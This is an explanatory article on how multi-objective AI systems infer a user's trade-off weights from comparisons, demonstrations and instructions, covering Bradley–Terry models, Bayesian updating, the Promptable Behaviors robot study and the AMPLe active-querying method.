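# Inferring a user's trade-off weights for a multi-objective AI system

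## Reward dimensions, trade-off weights and what a comparison reveals

Preference elicitation for a multi-objective AI system means estimating how much each of several competing goals matters to a particular user. Developers commonly train language models and robots by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A single score cannot represent people who want different things from the same system. A lawyer may want every caveat when checking a contract, but only two lines when reading on a phone between meetings. Multi-objective systems therefore score each quality separately and combine the scores only once they have some estimate of what the user wants. They nearly always use a weighted sum, whose coefficients are the user's trade-off weights.

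Decision analysts faced this problem long before language models existed, when they helped people choose between cars or apartments. Much of the experimental evidence on how people state weights comes from their field.

### Scores, weights and the Pareto front

A chat assistant might have two reward dimensions, thoroughness and brevity, each running from 0 to 1. For one question, it has two possible outputs. Output P is long and detailed and scores (0.8, 0.3) for thoroughness and brevity. Output Q is short and scores (0.4, 0.9). Neither is better on both dimensions. An output scoring (0.3, 0.2) would be worse than P on both, so nobody who values these two qualities would pick it. Removing all such outputs leaves the Pareto front, the set of achievable score combinations in which no dimension can improve without another getting worse. For a whole model, researchers usually plot the front using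 average scores over many requests.

The front leaves open which of its points a given person should get. A weight vector settles that. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the thoroughness and brevity scores of an output $y$, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the weights. The weighted sum is

$$w_1 r_1(y) + w_2 r_2(y).$$

With weights (0.7, 0.3), P scores 0.65 and Q scores 0.55, so P is the better output for this user. With equal weights, P would score 0.55 and Q 0.65, so Q would be better.

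By convention, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The set of all such weight vectors is called a simplex. With two dimensions, the simplex is a line segment, and one number is enough to specify the user's weights, since the brevity weight is 1 minus the thoroughness weight. With three dimensions, it is a triangle, and each corner represents a user who cares about only one quality. In general, with $L$ dimensions there are $L-1$ numbers to infer.

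Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that an output that maximizes a weighted sum with all weights above zero always lies on the Pareto front, because improving one dimension without worsening another would have raised the sum. A weight of exactly zero breaks this guarantee, since the sum doesn't reward improvements in the ignored dimension, even when no other dimension gets worse. Points that maximize the sum for at least one weight vector are called supported points, and some points on the front maximize it for none. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) observe in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* that the set of solutions needed to serve every linear weight vector is typically much smaller than the full front, which makes it easier to compute.

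### Acting on a weight vector

Weights are useful only if the system can change its behaviour to match them. One way to do this is with a conditioned policy, a single model that takes the weights as part of its input. Lee and colleagues put them in the prompt in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, they draw a weight vector, write it into the prompt, and reward the answer with the sum of its scores on each objective, weighted by that vector. They asked one such model which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, elk and others. At equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, against 101.94 for eleven separate models, one for each weight setting they tested. Training made the model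 more responsive to the weights even on a pair of objectives new to it, where its behaviour spanned a range four to five times as wide as the base model's under the same prompts.

Merging works on parameters. Developers train one specialist per reward dimension from a common starting model and then average the specialists:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \lambda_t \theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ holds the parameters of the specialist for dimension $t$ and the proportions $\lambda_t$ sum to 1. The usual practice is to set each proportion equal to the user's weight. This is cheap, because a new user costs one averaging step and no training. But Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, caution that even accurate weights do not guarantee the intended trade-off in the merged model. A close relative mixes the specialists' predictions for each next word instead of their parameters,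 which means running all of them for every word. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines the two approaches.

The remaining option leaves the model unchanged and selects among its outputs. The system generates several candidates, scores each on every dimension, and returns the one with the highest weighted sum. *Learning Evaluation Models from Large Language Models for Sequence Generation* (2023) gives this rule for reranking with several rewards. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) evaluates personalized selection from pools of 64 candidates, using a trained ranker to score them. Selection needs no specialists, but the system must generate many candidates for every request, and the answer can be no better than the best one in the pool.

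### A weight has no meaning without a scale

All three mechanisms take a vector such as (0.5, 0.5) as given, but the weights represent a preference only in combination with the units of the scores. Suppose a developer rescales thoroughness to run from 0 to 2, so that P scores (1.6, 0.3) and Q scores (0.8, 0.9). Equal weights now select P by 0.95 to 0.85, whereas on the old scale they selected Q by 0.65 to 0.55, even though neither the answers nor the user has changed. Keeping the old preference requires halving the thoroughness weight to 0.25 and leaving the brevity weight at 0.5. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights become one third and two thirds.

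Real reward functions differ in scale far more than this, because developers often take them from unrelated sources. Shen and colleagues therefore standardize each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both estimated on separate data. A weight in their system measures how much one standard deviation of a quality is worth, so anyone using it in a system with other units would need to convert it first.

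Decision theory requires the weight on an attribute to grow with the range of values its scale covers, but people who state weights themselves tend to adjust them too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found this when they varied the ranges in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared ways of asking for weights. Direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. Two indirect methods, trade-off questions and swing weighting (in which people judge how much it matters to move an attribute from its worst level to its best), did respond, but by less than the theory requires. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, puts these results on an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is full adjustment: 0.12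 for Fischer's direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions.

Monat also gives an example of how under-adjustment can affect a decision. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars on the shortlist cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. An analyst rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 10 across the shortlist, so a $200 difference spans the whole price scale. With the weights unchanged, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins with 7.0 points although it is worst or joint worst on everything except price. The Accord, which is best on the other three attributes, gets 3.0. Full correction for range cuts the price weight to 0.179, and the Accord then wins easily. The partial correction that matches an index of 0.62 cuts the price weight only to 0.507, and the Cavalier still wins, 5.07 to 4.94. Monat built the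 example to show the problem at its worst, and he grants that under-adjustment often leaves the decision unchanged. He proposes to keep people's importance ratings and change the scales instead, so that each runs from the worst to the best value the person can imagine.

### Why systems seldom ask for the numbers

A system can ask users for their weights directly. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021), 100 online participants typed in percentages, totaling 100, to weight distance, risk and package collection for a robot crossing a map. They also rated each goal on a scale, compared the goals by name, and compared routes that each served one goal best. The researchers combined the four resulting weight vectors into a range for each weight and planned routes from those ranges. Participants preferred these routes to arbitrary ones about 63% of the time,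 compared with 50% expected by chance. Stated preferences therefore carry some information, but because the researchers pooled all four methods, the result doesn't show how much the typed percentages contributed.

Such numbers are hard to rely on partly because users don't know the scales. A chat user asked for "percent thoroughness" has no idea what one unit of the thoroughness score means. Zintgraf and colleagues add that numbers are an unnatural way to express a preference (people don't say they like a film "0.4 much") and that absolute ratings drift with mood, while comparisons are easier to give and usually more consistent over time. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, point out that people's preferences are often implicit, and that restating them in every prompt is tedious and error-prone. Having many dimensions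 makes setting weights harder still. One of the systems that Shen and colleagues built, for summarizing radiology reports, has 29 text metrics, and few radiologists would want to divide 100% among them.

More careful questioning helps, but it introduces its own biases. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people about apartments that differed in rent, commute and distance to shops. A typical question was how low the rent would have to fall for the reduction to be worth as much to them as the shortest commute. The attribute of middle importance to a person received an average weight of 0.272 when their most important attribute was the yardstick, and 0.331 when their least important one was. The two sets of weights often disagreed about which apartments were best, and their rankings of simulated apartments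 had an average correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Participants also had to produce a number at each step. Picking the better of two finished answers is easier, and it leaves the units to the system.

### One comparison as a cut through the possible weights

Return to P and Q, and suppose that the user never makes a mistake. P offers 0.4 more thoroughness than Q and 0.6 less brevity. Choosing P means that the gain outweighs the loss:

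$$0.4\,w_1 > 0.6\,(1 - w_1), \quad\text{which holds exactly when}\quad w_1 > 0.6.$$

The user's choice of P narrows the thoroughness weight from anywhere between 0 and 1 to above 0.6. Choosing Q would have put it below 0.6. A second comparison can lower the upper limit. Suppose output R scores (0.9, 0.2) and output S scores (0.7, 0.8). R is the better choice only if the weight is above 0.75, so a user who chose P and then S has a thoroughness weight between 0.6 and 0.75, even if they have never thought about that number.

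The same geometry applies with more dimensions. With three, the possible weights fill a triangle, and each comparison divides it with a straight line. The user's answer shows which side of the line their weights are on. The line's position depends on the pair being compared, so a system that chooses pairs well needs fewer answers.

A comparison gives a noiseless system no information about the weights if one output is better on every dimension, because that output wins under every weight vector. Repeating similar comparisons is a less obvious waste. Shen and colleagues prove that comparisons directly inform the system only about directions in which the compared outputs differ, and that $n$ comparisons cover at most $n$ of the $L-1$ directions. For the 29 radiology rewards, covering every direction once takes at least 28 comparisons. A hundred comparisons between long, thorough answers and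 short, shallow ones would reveal a good deal about the trade-off between length and depth but hardly anything about the other trade-offs.

### Noisy choices

Real users misread, get bored and change their minds, and they do so more often when two outputs are nearly as good as each other. The usual way to represent this is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice a logistic function of the score advantage. For weights $w$ and outputs A and B,

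$$\Pr(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{w\cdot r(A) - w\cdot r(B)}{\tau}\right)},$$

where $w\cdot r(A)$ is the weighted sum for A and $\tau$, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. For a user with weights (0.7, 0.3), P's advantage over Q is 0.65 minus 0.55, or 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1 the advantage divided by the temperature is 1, and the user picks P about 73% of the time. At 0.02 the figure is over 99%. At 1 it is 52%, barely better than a coin toss. Some researchers, Oh and colleagues among them, work with the inverse of the temperature and call it reliability; zero reliability means random answers and infinite reliability means no mistakes. Zintgraf and colleagues use a near relative of the model in which a random error with a bell-shaped distribution disturbs the user's impression of each option.

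The temperature is part of the scale problem. Doubling both the weights and the temperature leaves every choice probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a user with strong preferences from one who chooses consistently. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes the ambiguity, as Shen and colleagues show. They also explain why the temperature should not be set to 1. In their system, as in the example here, the score advantage can never exceed 1, so at that temperature a user would make the right choice only 73% of the time even on the most lopsided pair.

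### From choices to probable weights

Once mistakes are possible, a single answer can no longer rule anything out. It makes some weights more probable and others less so, and Bayes' rule gives the amounts. The prior is the probability that the system gives each weight vector before the user has answered anything. The posterior is the probability after the answers are in. For a known temperature,

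$$p(w \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; p(w) \times \prod_i \Pr(\text{choice}_i \mid w),$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the results still have to be divided by their total so that they sum to 1. In words: multiply each candidate's prior probability by how well that candidate predicts the choices that the user actually made.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only five thoroughness weights are possible, all equally probable at the start, and the temperature is 0.1. The user picks P over Q, then S over R.

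| Thoroughness weight | Prior | Chance of picking P | Posterior after P | Posterior after P, then S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 26.9% | 13.4% | 25.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 73.1% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 95.3% | 47.5% | 23.3% |

A noiseless analysis would have ruled out 0.5 after the first answer and 0.9 after the second. Because either answer might have been a mistake, each value instead keeps about a quarter of the probability.

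A system that acts on a single weight vector must derive one from the posterior. Oh and colleagues take the most probable vector, which in the table is 0.9 after one answer and 0.7 after two. Shen and colleagues take the posterior average, which has the smallest expected squared error and here gives 0.76 and then 0.67. The average shifts less with each answer, and with no answers it gives the prior's equal weights. The choice of prior matters most when there are few answers. Oh and colleagues start from a uniform prior over the simplex. Shen and colleagues' prior also favours no dimension, but they tune its spread for each task, and they infer the temperature from the same choices as the weights.

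Nothing in this method checks whether the reward dimensions are the right ones. If a user chooses P for its friendly tone, the posterior still moves towards thoroughness, and more choices of the same kind concentrate it there. Shen and colleagues work out that, given enough independent comparisons, such a posterior settles on the weights and temperature that best predict the user's choices on the kind of pairs shown. A different mix of pairs can lead to different values for the same user.

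## Promptable Behaviors, a home robot that infers weights from demonstrations, comparisons and instructions

A system can infer a user's weights from comparisons, demonstrations or instructions. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2024) tested all three on a simulated home robot. In this early side-by-side test, the robot and its five reward dimensions stay the same, and only the method of inferring the weights changes.

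The users' wishes come from short household scenarios. In one, the user is late for a meeting and needs an object quickly. In another it is midnight, a child is asleep, and the robot has to search without making a noise. Human experts chose a weight vector for the scenarios, and the researchers scored each estimate $\hat w$ by its cosine similarity to the expert vector $w$:

$$\cos(\hat w, w) = \frac{\hat w \cdot w}{\lVert \hat w \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}.$$

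This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they agree exactly and 0 when they put weight on entirely different dimensions.

### A policy trained on random weights

The robot's main task is to find a named object in an unfamiliar house, using only camera images. It has up to 500 steps, and it succeeds if it stops within a metre of the object with the object in view. The five reward dimensions score how it searches. Time efficiency subtracts 0.01 per step, and path efficiency rewards a direct route. House exploration adds 0.1 for each new location until the target comes into view, while object exploration rewards each new object seen. Safety penalizes the robot for being near places it cannot reach, which teaches it to keep away from walls and furniture. Finding the object adds 10 points whatever the weights are, because the researchers treat success as something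 every user expects.

The researchers train a policy conditioned on a weight vector, the camera image and the name of the target. They draw a new random weight vector for each episode. After 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses, they freeze the policy. To serve a new user, they then need only find five weights that sum to 1, with no further training.

The frozen policy's behavior changes with its weights. The researchers tested it in unseen houses, giving one dimension a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.125 each. With house exploration weighted highest, it took 159 steps on average and found the object 68% of the time. With time efficiency weighted highest, it took 52 steps and succeeded 56% of the time. A separate policy trained only for the house-exploration weights did much worse, with 351 steps and a 20% success rate.

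*Supplementary Material for Promptable Behaviors* (2024) compares ways of feeding the weights to the network. A lookup table of whole numbers gave a slightly higher success rate than the continuous encoding the researchers adopted (0.409 against 0.396). They rejected the lookup table because (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (8, 2, 2, 2, 2) express the same preference, so a search for the user's weights would have several right answers.

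All the inference methods assume that a person's preferences stay constant over time and that a weighted sum captures them. Hwang and colleagues state both assumptions and leave changing and non-linear preferences to future work.

### Weights from one demonstration

To give a demonstration, a person steers the robot through a simulated house. The system then looks for the weights under which the frozen policy would have been most likely to take the same actions. It minimizes

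$$L(w) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; w),$$

where $a_t$ is the person's action at step $t$, $s_t$ is what the robot had seen by then, and $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to that action under weights $w$. Gradient descent normally adjusts the parameters of a network. Here the network stays fixed and the descent adjusts only its five weight inputs, so it is fast. The system repeats the search from several starting points, one of them equal weights, and averages the results.

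In an example from Hwang and colleagues' conference slides, a user who has just moved in wants to find something while filming the layout of the house. From one demonstration, the system inferred weights of 0.463 for house exploration, 0.210 for path efficiency, 0.147 for safety, 0.093 for object exploration and 0.087 for time efficiency. It makes sense that house exploration has the largest weight, though the weights are fairly evenly spread. The researchers suspect that demonstrations are ambiguous, since several similar weight vectors can produce the same run. Averaging over starting points would even out the weights further. The person may also steer the robot badly, and a wrong turn in an unfamiliar house produces the same actions as a deliberate detour to see the extra room.

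Across the scenarios, one demonstration gave a similarity of 0.707.

### Pairs of runs, and estimates stuck in a corner

For comparisons, the user watches two runs and picks the one that suits the scenario better, or skips the pair if they look alike. The system totals each reward over each run and applies the Bradley–Terry model with the temperature fixed at 1. It returns the single weight vector that makes the user's choices most probable, rather than a posterior over weights.

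This needed an impractical number of answers to work well. Similarity was 0.356 after 20 pairs, 0.358 after 50, 0.505 after 100, 0.587 after 200 and 0.897 after 500.

Hwang and colleagues also measure how concentrated the estimated weights are, using a Gini index, and the results suggest what went wrong. Five equal weights score 0, and a vector with all its weight on one dimension scores 0.8, the maximum for five numbers. Pairwise estimates scored 0.800 at every sample size from 10 to 500, so the fitting procedure evidently put practically all the weight on a single dimension each time. However, the slides include one less concentrated estimate, with 0.682 on path efficiency.

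The form of the likelihood offers an explanation. Write $\Delta r_i$ for the scores of the chosen run minus those of the rejected run in comparison $i$, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function. When the score advantages are small,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(w \cdot \Delta r_i) \;\approx\; -n \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta r_i .$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, and a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner. That corner puts all the weight on the dimension in which the chosen runs had their largest total advantage. More answers make the choice of corner more reliable, but the estimate stays at a corner. Oh and colleagues saw the same drift toward corners when they simulated a similar procedure, and the error did not fall as answers accumulated. The robot's scores did eventually rise, probably because the experts' vectors lie fairly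 near corners. For an expert vector of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the right corner has a similarity of 0.949 and any other corner has a similarity of 0.158.

### Groups of runs as constraints

Hwang and colleagues address this by showing the user several runs at a time. The system picks two different regions of the simplex, generates a group of runs from each, and asks which group is better. In an example from the slides, one group uses weights of at least 0.5 on safety and the other uses weights of at least 0.5 on house exploration. If the user prefers the safety group, the system discards the region where house exploration has a weight of at least 0.5. After the last question, it chooses the most likely weight vector from those that remain.

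Grouping runs should help because the result of a single run depends on luck. A cautious robot may find the object at once if the object happens to be in the next room, and a second run in another house makes that less likely to mislead the user. The supplement proves a bound on the chance that the wrong group wins. In the proof's worst case, a run from the right group beats its counterpart about two thirds of the time, and a group must win at least two thirds of the pairings to count as preferred. The chance that the wrong group wins is then below 5% with five runs per group and about 11% with two. However, the proof relies on specially constructed pairs of runs, and the experiment sampled its runs differently.

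In the experiment, groups of two did best, with a similarity of 0.689 after 5 comparisons, 0.793 after 10 and 0.935 after 25. Each group question takes longer than an ordinary pair, so a fair comparison should count the runs a user has to watch. With 100 runs, similarity was 0.935 for groups of two (25 comparisons), 0.862 for groups of five (10 comparisons) and 0.358 for ordinary pairs (50 comparisons).

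It is less clear that the grouping itself caused the improvement. Oh and colleagues describe the ordinary pairs as randomly chosen, whereas the two groups always come from different parts of the weight space, so the user has a visible contrast to judge. The answers are also used differently, as limits on the weights. These limits could counteract the pull towards the corners, and the estimates from groups were in fact less concentrated, with Gini values mostly between 0.62 and 0.66. The drawback is that a mistaken answer can permanently exclude the user's true weights. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), Shao and colleagues (2023) also went beyond pairs of single runs, eliciting weights through comparisons between policies and sets of trajectories.

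### ChatGPT as a translator from words to weights

Instructions require the least effort from the user. The researchers gave ChatGPT a description of the task, a definition of each reward dimension, and a request such as "I don't want to disturb my child who is sleeping." They told it to return five weights that sum to 1 and to give the most important dimension much more weight than the least important. They tested four versions of the prompt: the basic one, one with six worked examples from six human experts, one that had ChatGPT reason step by step before answering, and one with both additions.

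Step-by-step reasoning raised similarity from 0.530 to 0.614. The examples alone barely changed the score, at 0.529, and combining them with reasoning lowered it to 0.482. This is odd, because two of the examples, one with a sleeping child and one with a user in a hurry to get to work, closely resemble test scenarios.

The prompt may be part of the reason. In the December 2023 version, Hwang and colleagues list safety as the fourth dimension and object exploration as the fifth, but the two examples about safety put their weight of 0.6 in fifth place. This gives a user with a sleeping child a preference for having the robot inspect many objects. The 2024 supplement corrects the examples but reports the same scores. Either the mistake was only in the printed prompt, or the published scores come from the faulty prompt.

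These are results for a 2023 chatbot. The only other language model in the test, Llama-2-70B, scored between 0.287 and 0.360, so the choice of model mattered. Later tests of turning language into weights include Bayesian Pairwise Merging and a navigation robot that first converts requests into rules.

### How much a similarity score is worth

The table shows the main results. A win rate is the share of cases in which people picked the run made for the scenario they had read. The researchers measured it for only one setting of each method.

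| Method | Answers | Runs watched | Cosine similarity | Gini index | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | none | 0.707 | 0.347 | 0.556 |
| Pairs | 20 | 40 | 0.356 | 0.800 | |
| Pairs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 0.800 | 0.552 |
| Pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 | 0.800 | |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 0.657 | 0.650 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 0.641 | 0.588 |
| ChatGPT, plain | 1 | none | 0.530 | 0.388 | |
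| ChatGPT, step by step | 1 | none | 0.614 | 0.391 | 0.600 |

A similarity of 0.6 or 0.7 is weak evidence of a good estimate, because weights are never negative. Two weight vectors therefore can't point in opposite directions, and even a guess made without any information about the user can score well. With five dimensions, equal weights have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.447, to a user who cares about only one dimension, and $\sqrt{2/5}$, or 0.632, to a user who splits the weight equally between two. Every ChatGPT score is below 0.632, and the scores for 20 and 50 pairs are also below 0.447.

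The experts' actual vectors were probably flatter than these extremes, which makes equal weights look even better. Three of the six worked examples put 0.6 on one dimension and 0.1 on each of the others. Equal weights have a similarity of 0.707 to such a vector, the same as the average score from a demonstration. The demonstrations are still useful because the estimate for the new home identified the right priority, which equal weights can't do, but identifying it adds little to the cosine similarity.

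The measure also doesn't penalize serious mistakes very heavily. If the expert puts 0.6 on safety and 0.1 on each other dimension, and the estimate puts the 0.6 on time efficiency instead, the similarity is still 0.375. Subtracting 0.2, the equal share, from every weight before taking the cosine would change that to −0.25 and make the error obvious. ChatGPT's weights were about as concentrated as those in the worked examples, so an average similarity of 0.5 or 0.6 suggests that its most heavily weighted dimension often differed from the experts'.

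Some disagreements of this kind hardly affect the robot's behaviour. In a second set of simulated homes, Hwang and colleagues gave one dimension ten times the weight of each of the others. The weights that favour time efficiency and those that favour safety have a similarity of only 0.22. Yet the robot took 156 steps on average with the first and 157 with the second, and its scores on every dimension except path efficiency differed by less than 2%. A system that confused users with these two sets of weights would score badly on weight similarity, but the users might see little difference.

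### What five people chose

Human judgments avoid some of these problems. Five participants each judged 50 pairs of runs per method. After reading a scenario, they saw one run generated with the weights inferred for it and another generated with the weights for a different scenario, and picked the run that suited the scenario better. A method that always inferred equal weights would win half the time, so the win rate has a natural baseline of 50%, which cosine similarity lacks.

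Groups of two scored highest at 0.650, compared with 0.552 for ordinary pairs. Hwang and colleagues describe this as a 17.8% improvement, which is relative; the absolute gap is 9.8 percentage points. ChatGPT with step-by-step reasoning came second at 0.600, above groups of five (0.588) and demonstrations (0.556), although both had scored clearly higher than ChatGPT on similarity.

Part of the explanation may be that participants judged each run against a written scenario, and ChatGPT had read nearly the same words. The other methods had to infer the scenario from a person's driving or choices, and could lose some of it. Because the weights were only weakly linked to behaviour, some of ChatGPT's errors would also have had little effect on the runs. Demonstrations were at a disadvantage because flat weights make the runs for different scenarios look alike, which gives participants fewer differences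 to judge by.

ChatGPT's second place may also be due to chance. Each win rate rests on 250 judgments. Even if these were all independent, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be about 4.4 points, the same as ChatGPT's lead over demonstrations. The lead of groups of two over ordinary pairs is more than twice that size and much harder to attribute to chance. Hwang and colleagues report an average p-value of 0.021 for their tests, but some individual comparisons could still fall short of significance.

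The five participants stood in for imaginary users rather than judging a robot fitted to their own tastes, so the researchers had a known answer to test against. *CRED* (2026), a later robot study in which people answered six comparisons per task, also assigned the preferences. Its participants had to favour a robot that kept away from electronics on a table, or off asphalt roads. A few of its results were outliers, possibly because some participants had not followed the instructions.

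## AMPLe, which picks each question to halve the possible weights

The home robot needed hundreds of ordinary pairs, apparently chosen at random, and its estimates still ended up in a corner of the simplex. In 2025, Oh and colleagues presented AMPLe (Active Multi-dimensional Preference Learning), a method for language models that addresses both problems. It chooses each comparison by how much the answer would narrow down the weights, and it updates its estimates using a simpler likelihood that doesn't push them towards the corners. Developers supply the reward functions in advance, along with a model that can follow a weight vector.

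### Splitting the belief in half

AMPLe starts from a uniform prior over the simplex. In each round, it selects two outputs from a pool, the user picks the better one, and AMPLe updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. Its estimate is the most probable weight vector, with ties broken at random.

To select the pair, AMPLe works out how probable each of the two possible answers is under its current belief $p$. The smaller of these probabilities is the pair's score:

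$$\alpha(x) = \min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[L(y \mid x; w)\big],$$

where $x$ is the pair, $y$ is the answer, and $L$ is the probability of that answer from a user with weights $w$. The two probabilities sum to 1, so no pair can score above 0.5. The pair with the highest score is the one whose answer is hardest to predict, and either answer will count against about half of the belief.

The idea is older than language models. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analysed a procedure that finds the right hypothesis among many by always asking the question that splits the remaining ones most evenly. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar principle to a simulated self-driving car. The system generated each pair of driving trajectories to rule out as much as possible of the remaining volume of weights.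 It learned faster than systems that did not choose their questions, and the researchers also tested it with real people.

Suppose the assistant from earlier, whose two dimensions are thoroughness and brevity, has a user who never makes a mistake and whose true thoroughness weight is 0.7. Every pair that involves a trade-off has a tipping point, the thoroughness weight at which both outputs score the same. For P and Q it was 0.6. Under a uniform prior, the best first question has a tipping point of 0.5. The user picks the more thorough output, which leaves weights from 0.5 to 1. The next question has a tipping point of 0.75, and the user picks the briefer output, leaving 0.5 to 0.75. The third has a tipping point of 0.625, and the user picks the more thorough output, leaving 0.625 to 0.75. Three answers have cut the range to an eighth of its original length, and ten would cut it to about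 a thousandth.

A real pool rarely contains a pair with exactly the right tipping point, so AMPLe picks the pair whose tipping point is closest. With three or more dimensions, AMPLe uses random samples of weight vectors to estimate how evenly a pair's tipping line or plane splits the belief.

### What a wrong answer does

Halving of this kind breaks down as soon as the user makes a mistake. AMPLe therefore sets a floor, $\gamma$, under the probability of any answer:

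$$L(y \mid x; w) = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma & \text{if } w \text{ favours the chosen output},\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The floor lies between 0 and 0.5, and a floor of 0 gives the error-free halving above. Suppose the same user mistakenly picks the briefer output on the first question, then answers every later question correctly. The table shows how the belief changes with floors of 0 and 0.1, assuming that a perfectly halving pair is always available.

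| Question | No floor: weights left | Floor of 0.1: most probable weights | Floor of 0.1: belief in weights above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong answer) | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.28 to 0.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.5 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.438 to 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.5 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.469 to 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.5 or 0.57 to 1 | 92% |
| 6 | 0.484 to 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.5 or 0.57 to 0.76 | 85% |
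| 7 | 0.492 to 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.76 | 97% |

Without the floor, the estimate rises toward 0.5 but can never pass it. The floor lets the estimate recover, and the most probable range contains the true weight again after seven questions. The mistake adds about four questions, because three correct answers from the start would have given a range of 0.60 to 0.72.

For a given set of answers, the size of the floor doesn't change the estimate. Each contradicted answer multiplies a weight vector's probability by $\gamma$ instead of $1-\gamma$, so the most probable vectors are always those that contradict the fewest answers. The floor affects only how far each answer shifts the belief, and therefore which question comes next. This helps explain why Oh and colleagues saw little change when they varied the floor from 0.1 to 0.3.

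### Theorem 4.1 and a reliability set too low

Oh and colleagues justify giving up the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model with their Theorem 4.1, which covers the ordinary update, with a logistic likelihood, a finite reliability and no floor. They prove that if the questions are random, the estimate may never approach the true weights, however many answers the user gives.

The proof is a counterexample with two dimensions. The true weights are (0.1, 0.9), the user never errs, and the system assumes a reliability of 1. In every pair but one, the first output scores 1 point lower than the second on dimension one and the same on dimension two, so the user picks the second. In the remaining pair, the first output scores 4 points lower on dimension one and 1 point higher on dimension two. The user picks the first, since a gain of 0.9 outweighs a loss of 0.4. With 20 or more pairs in the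 pool, the answers to the common pairs outweigh the answer to the remaining one, and the estimate goes to (1, 0), almost the opposite of the true weights.

The wrongly set reliability causes this failure. A user with these weights and a true reliability of 1 would pick the better output of a common pair only 52% of the time, because its weighted advantage is just 0.1. The user in the proof picks it every time. With reliability fixed at 1, the estimate can fit this consistency only by raising the weight on dimension one. Even a weight of 1 gives the choice a probability of only 73%, so the estimate moves all the way to the corner.

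If the weights had no fixed sum, they could compensate for the error. Multiplying both by a large number has the same effect as raising the reliability, and it would fit every answer while preserving their ratio. On the simplex, the weights must sum to 1, which rules this out. If the user's reliability really were 1, the same procedure would converge on the right weights, because the share of mistakes would show how small the advantage is. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to guess the reliability, but not a reason to reject logistic likelihoods. Another remedy is to estimate the temperature along with the weights, as Bayesian Pairwise Merging does.

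AMPLe does better on the counterexample, though not perfectly. Every weight below 0.2 on dimension one agrees with all the answers, and no pair in the pool can separate the weights in that range, so the estimate is a random draw from it. Oh and colleagues give the expected error as zero, but it should be about 0.07.

### Theorem 4.2 and its borrowed proof

Theorem 4.2 is the convergence guarantee for AMPLe itself. The tipping lines of all the pairs in the pool cut the simplex into cells, and no answer can distinguish two weight vectors in the same cell. If every cell is narrower than $\varepsilon$, the probability that the estimate misses the true weights by more than $\varepsilon$ has an upper bound that starts below 1 and falls with each answer. Oh and colleagues write in the main text that this bound goes to zero, but the formal statement does not include that claim.

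The AMPLe paper gives no proof and refers to Nowak's *Noisy Generalized Binary Search*. In his fuller treatment, Nowak proves that the error falls exponentially, but only for a modified rule that sometimes picks at random between two neighbouring questions. He notes that AMPLe's plain rule of taking the most even split does not readily yield such a bound. His guarantee is also loose. With 1,000 cells, wrong answers 10% of the time and a floor of 0.2, it takes about 100 questions to guarantee a 95% chance of finding the right cell, compared with about ten for a user who never errs.

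Theorem 4.2 also requires the floor to exceed the user's error rate on the worst pair in the pool. This is hard to satisfy when some pairs are nearly tied for the user, because the error rate on those is close to 50%. Halving makes the problem worse because it leads to such pairs being chosen. As the belief narrows around the true weights, any pair that splits it must be one where the preferred output changes at weights near the true ones, so the user values the two outputs almost equally.

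### Even splits and hard questions

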